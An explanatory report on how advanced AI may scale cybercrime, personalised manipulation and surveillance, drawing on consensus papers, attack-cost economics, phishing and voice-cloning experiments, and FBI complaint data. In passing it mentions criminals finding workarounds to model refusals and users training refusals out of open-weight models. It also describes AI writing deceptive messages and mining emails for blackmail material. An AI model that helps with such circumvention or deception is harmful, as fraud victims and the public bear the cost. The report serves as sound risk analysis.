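# Large-scale cybercrime, personalised mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance as risks of advanced AI

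## What the three harms are and where the grouping comes from

Large-scale cybercrime, personalised mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance are three harms that some AI researchers expect to grow as artificial intelligence becomes more capable. Swindlers, propagandists and secret police practised them long before AI, mostly by hand. Such a harm is "societal-scale" when it damages a large part of a population, or the institutions that population depends on, whether in one event or through many small ones.

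Cybercrime covers both breaking into computers and deceiving the people who use them. For example, a criminal clones a man's voice from a video clip and uses it to phone his grandmother, who sends money because she believes he has been in a car accident. Security specialists call this social engineering, and the cloned voice is a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Cybercrime becomes large-scale when a few people can place thousands of such calls, or when ransomware (software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment) shuts down a chain of hospitals.

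Manipulation is harder to define. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. The report contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument, but notes that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Manipulation is personalised when the sender fits the message to what they know about the receiver. Suppose a campaign sends different messages to two neighbours in the week before a referendum, and neither knows that both messages came from the same campaign. One neighbour, who has been searching for cancer clinics, reads that a yes vote will close the local hospital. The other, who has just bought a house, reads that a yes vote will push up mortgage rates.

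Surveillance is pervasive when it covers nearly everybody, including people who aren't suspected of anything. For example, street cameras and a woman's phone location history could show that she stopped briefly at the edge of a demonstration on her way home. Months later, an official screening job applicants could find this out by typing a question. Records like these are called bulk data. They describe large numbers of people, most of whom are of no individual interest to whoever holds the records.

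Some victims in these examples learn much more than others about what happened to them. The grandmother probably finds out within a day, the neighbours may never find out, and the passer-by knows only that she didn't get the job. We should therefore expect many more complaints about fraud than about the other two harms, however common each one is.

### The AI systems involved

Much of the recent concern is about language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build them in stages. In pre-training, a network predicts the next word throughout an enormous quantity of text. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and the training procedure shifts them to reduce the prediction errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading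 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, the developer uses selected examples and human ratings to make the model useful as an assistant and to train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a fraud. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Related systems produce images, video and speech.

Refusals prevent only some misuse, because harmful and harmless requests often look alike. A bank training its staff and a criminal trying to rob it may both ask for a convincing fake email from the head of accounts.

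An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, with extra software that lets it plan, act, check the result and try again. It can book a flight, for example, rather than just explain how, as a chatbot would. This matters for misuse because someone misusing a chatbot has to carry each answer over to the next step themselves, while an agent can do many of the steps alone.

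Developers also choose who gets the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. If it publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. Researchers can study an open-weight model, people can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect, and a clinic can keep patient data on its own machines. But the developer can't recall the model or see what people do with it, and users can remove its refusals with some further training. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. So a safeguard that works only on a company's own servers may not keep a given level of capability away from criminals for long.

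### The 2023 paper and its forerunners

The grouping comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short consensus paper from October 2023. It describes what they feared from future AI systems and what they wanted governments and companies to do. Most of the 24 authors were AI researchers, but they included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), in May 2024.

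The key passage, under the heading "Societal-scale risks", barely changed between the two. According to this passage, AI systems that are not carefully designed and deployed threaten to amplify social injustice, erode social stability and weaken the shared understanding of reality that a society rests on, and could enable "large-scale criminal or terrorist activities". The next sentence adds that, "especially in the hands of a few powerful actors", AI could entrench global inequities or facilitate "automated warfare, customized mass manipulation, and pervasive surveillance". The word "cybercrime" appears a little further down, in the argument that these harms could escalate towards catastrophe if people lost control of autonomous AI.

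The three harms come from a list of about eight, which doesn't group them separately. It still makes sense to take them together because people inflict all three on others deliberately, and each works mainly through information, which is what language models handle. Of the other harms on the list, social injustice can grow without anyone intending it, and warfare needs weapons.

The condition about powerful actors applies to manipulation and surveillance but not to crime. Bengio and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a fraudster needs little more than a model and a list of phone numbers, while watching a population takes access to its cameras, phone records and databases, which mostly belong to states and large companies. Whoever controls the communication channels likewise has an advantage in sending tailored messages to a whole public. Bengio and colleagues write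 "especially", which leaves room for small groups that manipulate or spy. If they are right, the harms call for different policies. Restricting powerful AI to a few actors might hold back criminals, but it would not restrain a government or company that was already one of those few.

In the 2023 version, Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous self-replication, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. In the 2024 version, they added "large-scale persuasion" and weapons development to the examples. Neither list includes surveillance, which would be an odd thing to test a model for because the danger depends so heavily on what data the model's owner can give it.

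The passage gives experts' judgement about what could happen and contains no measurements or incidents. The 2023 version cites four works for its sentence on warfare, manipulation and surveillance: a taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on harms from increasingly agentic systems, Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The *Science* version adds two more, on foundation models and on the social impact of generative AI.

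Neither version cites the best-known earlier survey of the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), or shares an author with it. The survey came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and grouped threats by whether they affected digital, physical or political security. Digital security included hacking and the automated deception of computer users, physical security covered drones and other machines, and political security covered surveillance, targeted propaganda and fabricated video. The survey therefore covered all three harms five years before the consensus paper, and it already put manipulation and surveillance under one heading. Brundage and colleagues also made a version of the point about powerful actors. They thought the political threats were most significant in authoritarian states, but warned that democracies might also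 find it harder to sustain truthful public debate.

They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. AI would also make possible some new attacks that no human workforce could have managed, and attacks would tend to be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so they were writing about the early 2020s, before the general public had used a modern chatbot.

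### Where the three fall in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest to an official classification. Governments launched the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the consensus paper, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, which covers general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task).

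Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means using AI to cause harm on purpose. A malfunction is a failure of the system itself, ranging from fabricated facts to a loss of human control. Systemic risks come from deploying AI widely across society, such as disruption of the labour market and damage to human autonomy.

Crime is covered in two sections under malicious use. One, on AI-generated content and criminal activity, covers fraud, extortion and sexual deepfakes, and the other covers cyberattacks. Manipulation also has its own section under malicious use, though it doesn't fit there neatly. An app built to keep its users talking may foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs without anyone intending harm, and closely related concerns about autonomy are listed under systemic risks. The source describes its categories as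 "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

The 2026 report has no section on surveillance, though the subject comes up elsewhere. In discussing how societies can become more resilient, for instance, Bengio and colleagues warn that AI which helps a government analyse vast streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control. Earlier editions gave more room to the related subject of privacy. The summary of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed "scams, fake media, or privacy violations" together as harms that AI could already cause. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, discussed privacy at some length, including the malicious use of AI to violate other people's privacy. For 2026, the writers narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capability and left privacy, bias, copyright and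 environmental effects to other assessments, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

Bengio and colleagues say that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, so leaving surveillance out shouldn't imply that it is unlikely or minor. Surveillance also fits their scheme poorly for two reasons. Much of the technology isn't general-purpose, since a face-recognition system does one task. And the people who run it often don't think of themselves as malicious. A police force that records everyone entering a station will say that it is preventing crime. Brundage and colleagues avoided this problem by judging harm from the victim's point of view, which is probably the only way to keep surveillance in the same category as fraud.

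### Capability, use and harm

Claims about AI risk often conflate three things that need different evidence: what a system can do in a test, what people have used it for, and what damage followed. Voice cloning shows the difference. In one experiment reported by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, which is evidence of capability. Documented cases in which criminals imitated an executive or a family member and got money are evidence of use, and the money lost is harm. None of this shows how much fraud there would have been without AI. Estimating that would require systematic figures on how common and costly such crimes are. These are scarce, partly because embarrassed victims and companies keep quiet.

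Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, or because the test covers one isolated skill when a real attack needs twenty in a row. It may also score badly because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Outsiders have sometimes got a model to hack better than it did in pre-release tests just by giving it better supporting software. Uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it, are more informative. The difference between the groups measures what the AI contributed, at least under the study's conditions.

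Most evidence of actual use comes from AI companies that catch customers breaking their rules and from security firms that investigate attacks. Both see only some cases. A company can't observe someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer, and it chooses which cases to publish.

Harm is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI. Bengio and colleagues try to do this for several kinds of cyber threat by comparing trends between 2024 and 2025 with what was known about attackers' use of AI. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, was rising. They think AI very likely contributed, since the task is well within its abilities and several sources describe criminals using it. Data theft was also rising. By one industry count, the volume taken by ten major ransomware families went up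 by 93%. Some of these attackers were confirmed to have used AI, but Bengio and colleagues judge that its contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes, though they allow that some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. Better detection can also raise the numbers when nothing else has changed.

With surveillance, it is less clear what to count than with fraud, where money goes missing. If people stay away from a demonstration because they expect a camera to recognise them, the harm is something that didn't happen, so no incident database will record it.

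## Why falling costs can turn a limited harm into a large one

Deceiving, persuading or watching one person closely used to take hours of skilled human work. A swindler had to learn about a family before phoning the grandmother, a campaign had to send somebody to each door, and the police needed several officers to follow one suspect around the clock. Most people were safe from this attention because targeting them took too much work. AI can do much of the same work for far less money. The increase in harm depends on what each attempt yields, which parts of the work stay slow, and how the targets respond.

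### When an attempt pays

An attempt pays, on average, when

p × V > c

Suppose a swindler succeeds in 1% of his attempts. If each attempt costs $200, he spends an average of $20,000 per success, so he must take at least that much from each victim to break even. If an attempt costs $2, he needs only $200 from each victim. Far more people can send a stranger $200 than $20,000, so the lower cost gives him many more potential victims.

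Cormac Herley of Microsoft, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives essentially this condition for crimes committed for money. He insists that the cost c include finding victims and turning access into cash, expenses people often forget when they call cybercrime nearly free.

When each attempt costs almost nothing, a scheme can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds. Schneier's *The Economics of Spam* quotes researchers who infiltrated a spam network and watched it send almost 350 million emails, which led to 28 sales and $2,731.88 in revenue. That is less than a thousandth of a cent per email, too little to pay people to do the same work.

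The attacker's gain, V, may be much smaller than the harm. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. So an attempt can be worth making for the attacker even when it earns very little and costs everyone else a hundred times as much.

Spam is what Herley calls a scalable attack, meaning that doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Personal attacks were not scalable, because someone had to find out about each person. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing the name may occasionally let an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Attackers who worked person by person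 therefore had to look for unusually valuable targets, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*.

Attackers also had to avoid wasting effort on people who would never pay, a problem that Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) analyses. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a scheme, and the swindler needs one success in 20 attempts to cover his costs. By Herley's calculation, he must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among people who would fall for it than among everyone else. Even a mammogram, by the figures Herley cites, is only about 14 times more likely to come back positive for a woman who has breast cancer than for one who doesn't. But if each attempt became a hundred times cheaper, one success in 2,000 would be enough, and the trait would need to be only five times more common.

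V can be something other than money, such as a vote sought by a political party or the name of a strike organiser sought by a security ministry. Neither organisation has to make a profit, but both have budgets, so a lower c still lets them reach more people.

### The work that stays slow

The $2 attempt assumed that the whole cost fell a hundredfold. Usually AI speeds up only part of the work. If a share s of it becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

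1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour job a hundred times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, the other 10 remain, and the job takes 10.9 hours. The whole job is then only about 9 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than 10 times faster. If costs fall in line with hours, the $200 attempt now costs about $22, and the swindler needs targets worth about $2,200, not the $200 that a hundredfold speedup of the whole job would allow.

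Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a task is limited by the time the other parts take. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, uses the law to show that speeding up a fifth of the work twentyfold makes the whole only 1.235 times faster. The paper also notes that real work isn't strictly sequential. When different people handle different steps at once, the slowest step limits output, and *Constraint Migration* (2026) proves for a simple model of this kind that output rises only if every step that was limiting it improves. For example, a gang whose money launderers are already working at full capacity won't earn more by finding victims faster.

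*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare real figure for s. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance scams in Southeast Asia, many of whom traffickers had forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust by text message, which language models can also do. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. With s at 0.87, the speed-up can't exceed 7.7. This limit is rough, because 87% is a share of staff rather than of hours, and a gang that no longer needs 260 people to write messages can spend the savings on more launderers.

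Moving the money is often the slow part of fraud. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a theft, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that is harder to recover. A mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley thinks that recruiting mules limits the business more than stealing passwords does. Other evidence fits this. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of eight anonymous online markets over six years, found that cash-out services had more listings and revenue than any other criminal service on sale. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites earlier work that found a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases from spam adverts.

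There is also a limit to what a victim can pay. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that its experts broadly agreed that the size of a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication.

Persuasion is limited mainly by how much attention people give it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a test in which 8,253 people saw an advert for a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and 73 had a conversation of any length with it. The paper estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, against $100 for human persuasion. That saving of about a quarter to a half may be too generous, because the estimate assumes that the chatbot would work as well on ordinary voters as on paid survey participants. Cheap messages also compete for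 the same readers, so attention may become more expensive as writing gets cheaper.

In surveillance, someone usually has to act on what the system finds. If software flags 10,000 people a day and the police can question only 50, flagging 20,000 makes little difference to most of them. But the protection of limited police time disappears if the response is automatic too, for example if a flag blocks someone's bank card. Even when the police can question only 50 people, those who know they could be among them may stay away from a demonstration.

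So a model's average skill is a poor guide to the harm it could do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, instead identifies the stages of an attack that require the most resources and assesses whether AI reduces those requirements.

### How defenders lower the chance of success

Defenders can respond to cheaper attacks by making each one less likely to work. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) adds the share of attacks blocked to the attacker's break-even condition. If every unblocked attack succeeds, attacking stops being profitable once defenders block more than 1 − c/V of attacks, where c is the cost of an attack and V is the value of the prize. For a prize of $1,000, blocking 80% of attacks removes the profit if each costs $200, but defenders must block 99.8% if each costs $2.

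Lohn (2026) argues in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that several mediocre defences can add up to a very good one. In his model, an attack has to get past every layer of an organisation's defences, and each layer works independently. If there are ten layers and each fails 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attacks succeeds is about one in a thousand. Each extra layer lets the organisation face 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so 17 more layers would make up for a millionfold increase in attacks.

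Attackers are harder to stop if they can remember how they beat one layer while they work on the next. The number of attempts they need then grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so the defender has to catch them along the way. In Lohn's example, each of 15 layers takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is then less than 5%, and doubling the detection rate cuts it to around one in a hundred million.

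These results come from a simplified model and concern organisations that can afford 15 defences. The grandmother may have only a spam filter, a cautious bank and the option of ringing her grandson back.

Mass attacks have also been easy to notice, since anyone who writes to millions of people alerts the defenders among them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of online forums where cybercriminals trade and talk, points out that generative AI can vary every message, which makes filters that look for known patterns less effective. But some forum users thought that so much automated content was making potential victims more suspicious. If so, criminals who send it are lowering p for other criminals as well as themselves.

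### More attempts, new actors and new acts

Lower costs can increase harm in three ways. People already engaged in a harmful activity may do more of it, other people may take it up, and someone may do harmful things that were never worth doing before. The evidence is strongest for the first of these.

Hughes and colleagues used a collection of more than 100 million posts, with data up to mid-2026, and found that AI had mainly helped trades that already depended on volume, such as websites built to earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Some of these markets were already crowded. As returns per website fell, people used AI to produce more websites, which pushed returns down further. Such a business may become a greater nuisance to everyone else while its profits barely grow.

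Falling costs don't necessarily bring in new attackers, because money isn't the only barrier. Brundage and colleagues had expected more attackers, but Hughes and colleagues found that novices gained little from AI coding help, because they could already get ready-made scripts and didn't know enough to correct the AI's mistakes. Skilled users benefited more. Refusals by AI models were also a barrier, since by late 2024 forum users were complaining that workarounds often stopped working within a week.

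The barrier may be lower for persuasion, which needs no code. *Tailored Truths* (2025) estimates that engaging a town of up to 50,000 people in online debate would cost on the order of $50, if everyone were reachable online. A small group could spend that on a council election, but the $50 covers only the debates and doesn't guarantee that anyone changes their mind. Fraud could also become feasible for smaller groups if software replaced most of the workforce. Gressel and colleagues note that police can't raid a language model as they can a compound where scammers work.

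The main argument that falling costs could make new kinds of harmful act possible comes from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025). Attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. Cheap AI could let them tailor an attack to each of those millions. Ordinary ransomware, for instance, makes the same threat to everyone, whereas a model could read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to keep private.

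Carlini and colleagues tested part of this idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. Searching the emails for passwords and card numbers with a language model cost $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee. In the same emails, a model working without human help found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague. Searches at that price would be useful to both blackmailers and secret police. The price is also falling. One small model already did better than the original GPT-4 had at launch, for a hundredth of the price.

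This shows that the act is possible but doesn't show that anyone is doing it at scale. Hughes and colleagues found no new markets or kinds of target in their data beyond small variations on existing businesses.

### Where economists disagree

Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. They think crowded markets and the tedious work of running a business have held most cybercriminals back, rather than the difficulty of writing code, and will continue to do so. Their view follows an earlier account of cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who can't raise outside investment. The researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, compares them to people running a tech startup with only the financial infrastructure of a very small business.

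Carlini and colleagues ask what will become profitable as prices fall, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The forum evidence is fairly strong for the small-time criminals who use open forums, but weaker for closed, professional gangs, which are most able to invest in something new. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful tools would normally have appeared for sale on the forums by now. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the gangs being willing to sell.

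Another disagreement is about whether bottlenecks protect us. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in the draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do well, will restrain economic growth from AI. The bottleneck formula uses much the same reasoning. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks weak links could speed up the risks even while they slow the benefits, because a chain fails when one link breaks. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage without automating anything else.

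Florêncio and Herley had rejected this kind of weakest-link reasoning for ordinary internet users, because a mass attacker must make money on average and most weaknesses never earn enough to justify the effort. Both views can be right, because they concern different attackers. A thief has to get paid, but someone who wants to shut down a power grid doesn't need a money mule, and the damage is worth the same to him however much money his victims have.

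## Fraud and impersonation

Most fraud is carried out through conversation, which language models are good at. The romance scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia show where these models can be used. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed insiders, divide the scams into three stages. First, a worker chats with a stranger and tries to learn their age, job, family situation and investing experience, so that the team can judge whether the person has enough money and is lonely enough to pursue. The worker then spends weeks or months posing as a friend or lover. Finally, a senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to pay money into a fake investment site, which displays invented profits and demands fees when the victim tries to withdraw.

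By 2025 AI had a part in much of this. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used its translations to write to victims in Spanish, Arabic or Italian. They also used it to adjust the tone of messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. For occasional short video calls, they used face-swapping software. A minority of insiders described trials in which one worker used AI to handle several conversations at once. But none described a scam that ran without people, and forced labour still cost less than enough AI to replace it. The researchers found the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so we can't infer from their answers how common AI is across the whole industry.

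AI can also help fraudsters choose victims. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reports in its assessment of online crime, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), that fraudsters increasingly use voice bots to screen people in bulk before human callers take over. The agency also describes AI-assisted impersonation of bank helpdesks, police officers and chief executives.

### AI-written messages against human ones

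In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, and recorded who clicked the link. An ordinary spam email got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails by human experts got clicks from 54%, as did emails that AI researched and wrote by itself. AI emails with some human correction got 56%.

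Heiding and colleagues describe the AI's result as 350% better than ordinary spam, but the human experts did equally well. The experts wrote one email for all 25 people in their group, while the AI looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually. The AI's tailored emails therefore got no more clicks than the experts' single email. With groups this small, however, a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed. Clicking also only took participants to a survey, and they had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them less wary.

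*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of research on AI and network security, describes a 2024 study with a similar result. AI-written phishing emails that seemed to come from inside the recipient's organisation worked as well as emails by communications professionals.

AI-written phishing emails compare better with those of ordinary criminals. In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. However, a comparison like this depends heavily on which human emails the researchers pick, because some stories get far more clicks than others, even without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes a 2017 experiment, before modern chatbots, in which researchers sent fake phishing emails to 7,225 students. On average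 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration.

Personal details make phishing emails more persuasive, but by less than we might expect. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had AI write phishing emails to 180 American workers using four levels of personal information, from just the name of their workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each additional level made workers rate the emails 2.4 points more convincing out of 100 and raised the odds that they said they would click by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, that adds up to about 7 points and a doubling of the odds. Wrong or vague details made people more suspicious. Among workers who said they wouldn't click, more detail meant that fewer said they would report the email and more said they would delete it. If people behave that way at work, security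 teams will hear less about the most carefully targeted attacks. But the workers knew the emails were fake, and they may act differently when dealing with a full inbox.

A single email is also a poor test of a fraud that takes weeks. Gressel and colleagues therefore had 22 volunteers text with two partners every day for a week, without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

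This is the only result here in which AI clearly beat a person, and it should be read with some caution. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have done the job for months under threat of violence. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and installing a free app is much easier than handing over your savings. Still, the AI's advantage seems to have come from its attentiveness, which a worker with dozens of other chats to answer would find hardest to keep up.

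AI seems to write about as well as a skilled deceiver, at a much lower cost. At least for emails, it probably affects the cost of an attempt more than the chance of success. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, if the attacker can recover the cost of building the system.

### Whether people can recognise a cloned voice

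Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners take a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They cloned the voices of 220 people and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without telling them that AI was involved. The listeners had to say whether both clips came from the same person. When both were real recordings of one person, the median listener said "same" every time. When one was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. The median was only 11% for clips of two people with similar voices, so the listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything.

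Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips were easier to judge, and most clips lasted only a few seconds.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. In one experiment, 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, and in a second the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners were much better at spotting AI voices that weren't modelled on a particular person, judging only about 40% of them to be human. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and replaced any AI clips that had obvious glitches. A criminal could do the same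 with a recorded message but hardly during a live call.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 participants tried to tell AI voices from human ones in short clips written like the opening of a scam call. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The AI voices weren't clones of anyone, so this result conflicts with what Lavan and colleagues found. However, the study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's hearing. A better guide is a meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), which put average accuracy on fake audio at 62%, close to Barrington and colleagues' figures, though it is based on only eight results and has a wide margin of error.

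These experiments could overstate or understate how easily a grandmother would be fooled by a phone call in a clone of her grandson's voice. She knows his voice, which might help her notice a fake, but the listeners in all three experiments were hearing strangers. She would also be frightened and have no reason to think about AI, which might make her easier to fool than the listeners, most of whom were calm and had been asked to listen for a fake.

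Barrington and colleagues report that people do no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. Accuracy for video ranges from slightly better than chance to over 80% for political speeches, where viewers know the speaker well.

In one of the best-documented impersonations, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a phone call in January 2024 in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that the political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the calls. A magician made the recording for $150, using a voice-cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, was fined $1 million.

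The AI voice cost very little, but the calls still had to go through a phone company, which investigators could identify and punish. The fines don't show how many people stayed at home because of the call, so the case is much better evidence that AI voices are used in this way than that they cause harm.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes an AI-generated recording in which the principal of a Maryland high school seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. His employers put him on leave, and threats against him and his family led to police protection at his home.

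### What the FBI's complaints can show

The most detailed public count of AI-related fraud is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of reported losses.

| | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number in 2025 | 22,364 | 1,008,597 |
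| Reported losses | $893 million | $20.877 billion |
| Average loss | $39,900 | $20,700 |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |

The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was almost twice the overall average, but about two thirds of the gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other kinds, made up about a fifth of the AI complaints and only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, losses in the AI complaints were 22% above the average, and for all other crimes they were 11% above. Even these smaller gaps may not mean that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Well-organised gangs may be more likely to use AI and also better at taking large sums, and people who have lost their life savings may write longer complaints, with more room to mention AI.

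The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software could qualify even if the fraudsters never used AI. Complainants may also mistake a human impersonator's voice for an AI-generated one.

But the count must miss many cases in which the victim didn't know that AI was involved. A grandmother who gets a call from her grandson and then finds he was safe at home has some reason to suspect a cloned voice, but a man who spent three months texting a stranger can't know which messages a chatbot drafted. Only 2.7% of romance-fraud complaints and 6% of investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI, whereas every insider that Gressel and colleagues asked said that AI was part of the daily work. If those insiders' compounds are at all typical, AI played some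 part in many times more of these frauds than the complaints suggest.

The FBI points out that investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion in total, against $632 million in cases where the complaint mentioned AI, and takes this to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the rest of the $8 billion also includes frauds in which nobody used AI. The trade publication SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It is probably a minimum for losses in frauds where criminals used AI at some stage, but not for losses that AI caused, since many of the same victims would have lost the same money to criminals who didn't use it.

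The most publicised frauds account for little of the money lost. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a criminal imitates a relative in trouble. Companies reported about $30 million in losses from AI-related business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, but that was 1% of all losses from this type of fraud. Losses from AI-related employment fraud came to about $13 million, but this figure is a poor measure of the danger, because the FBI thinks fake job applicants, some of whom disguise their voices in online interviews, are generally seeking access to the employer's computer network.

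Older people are heavily exposed to fraud, but they don't seem to be much more exposed when it involves AI. Complainants aged 60 and over bore 39% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI and 37% of losses overall.

The FBI introduced the AI label in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare these figures with.

### A fraud boom with several causes

Fraud was growing quickly before chatbots could have contributed much. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November 2022. Losses then doubled again over the next three years, growing about 27% a year. The yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger in the later period, so these figures don't rule out an effect of AI.

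Cryptocurrency is a more obvious cause. It makes stolen money easier to move, which is often the slow part of fraud. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the reported total. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost Americans $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes it largely to the forced-labour operations in Southeast Asia.

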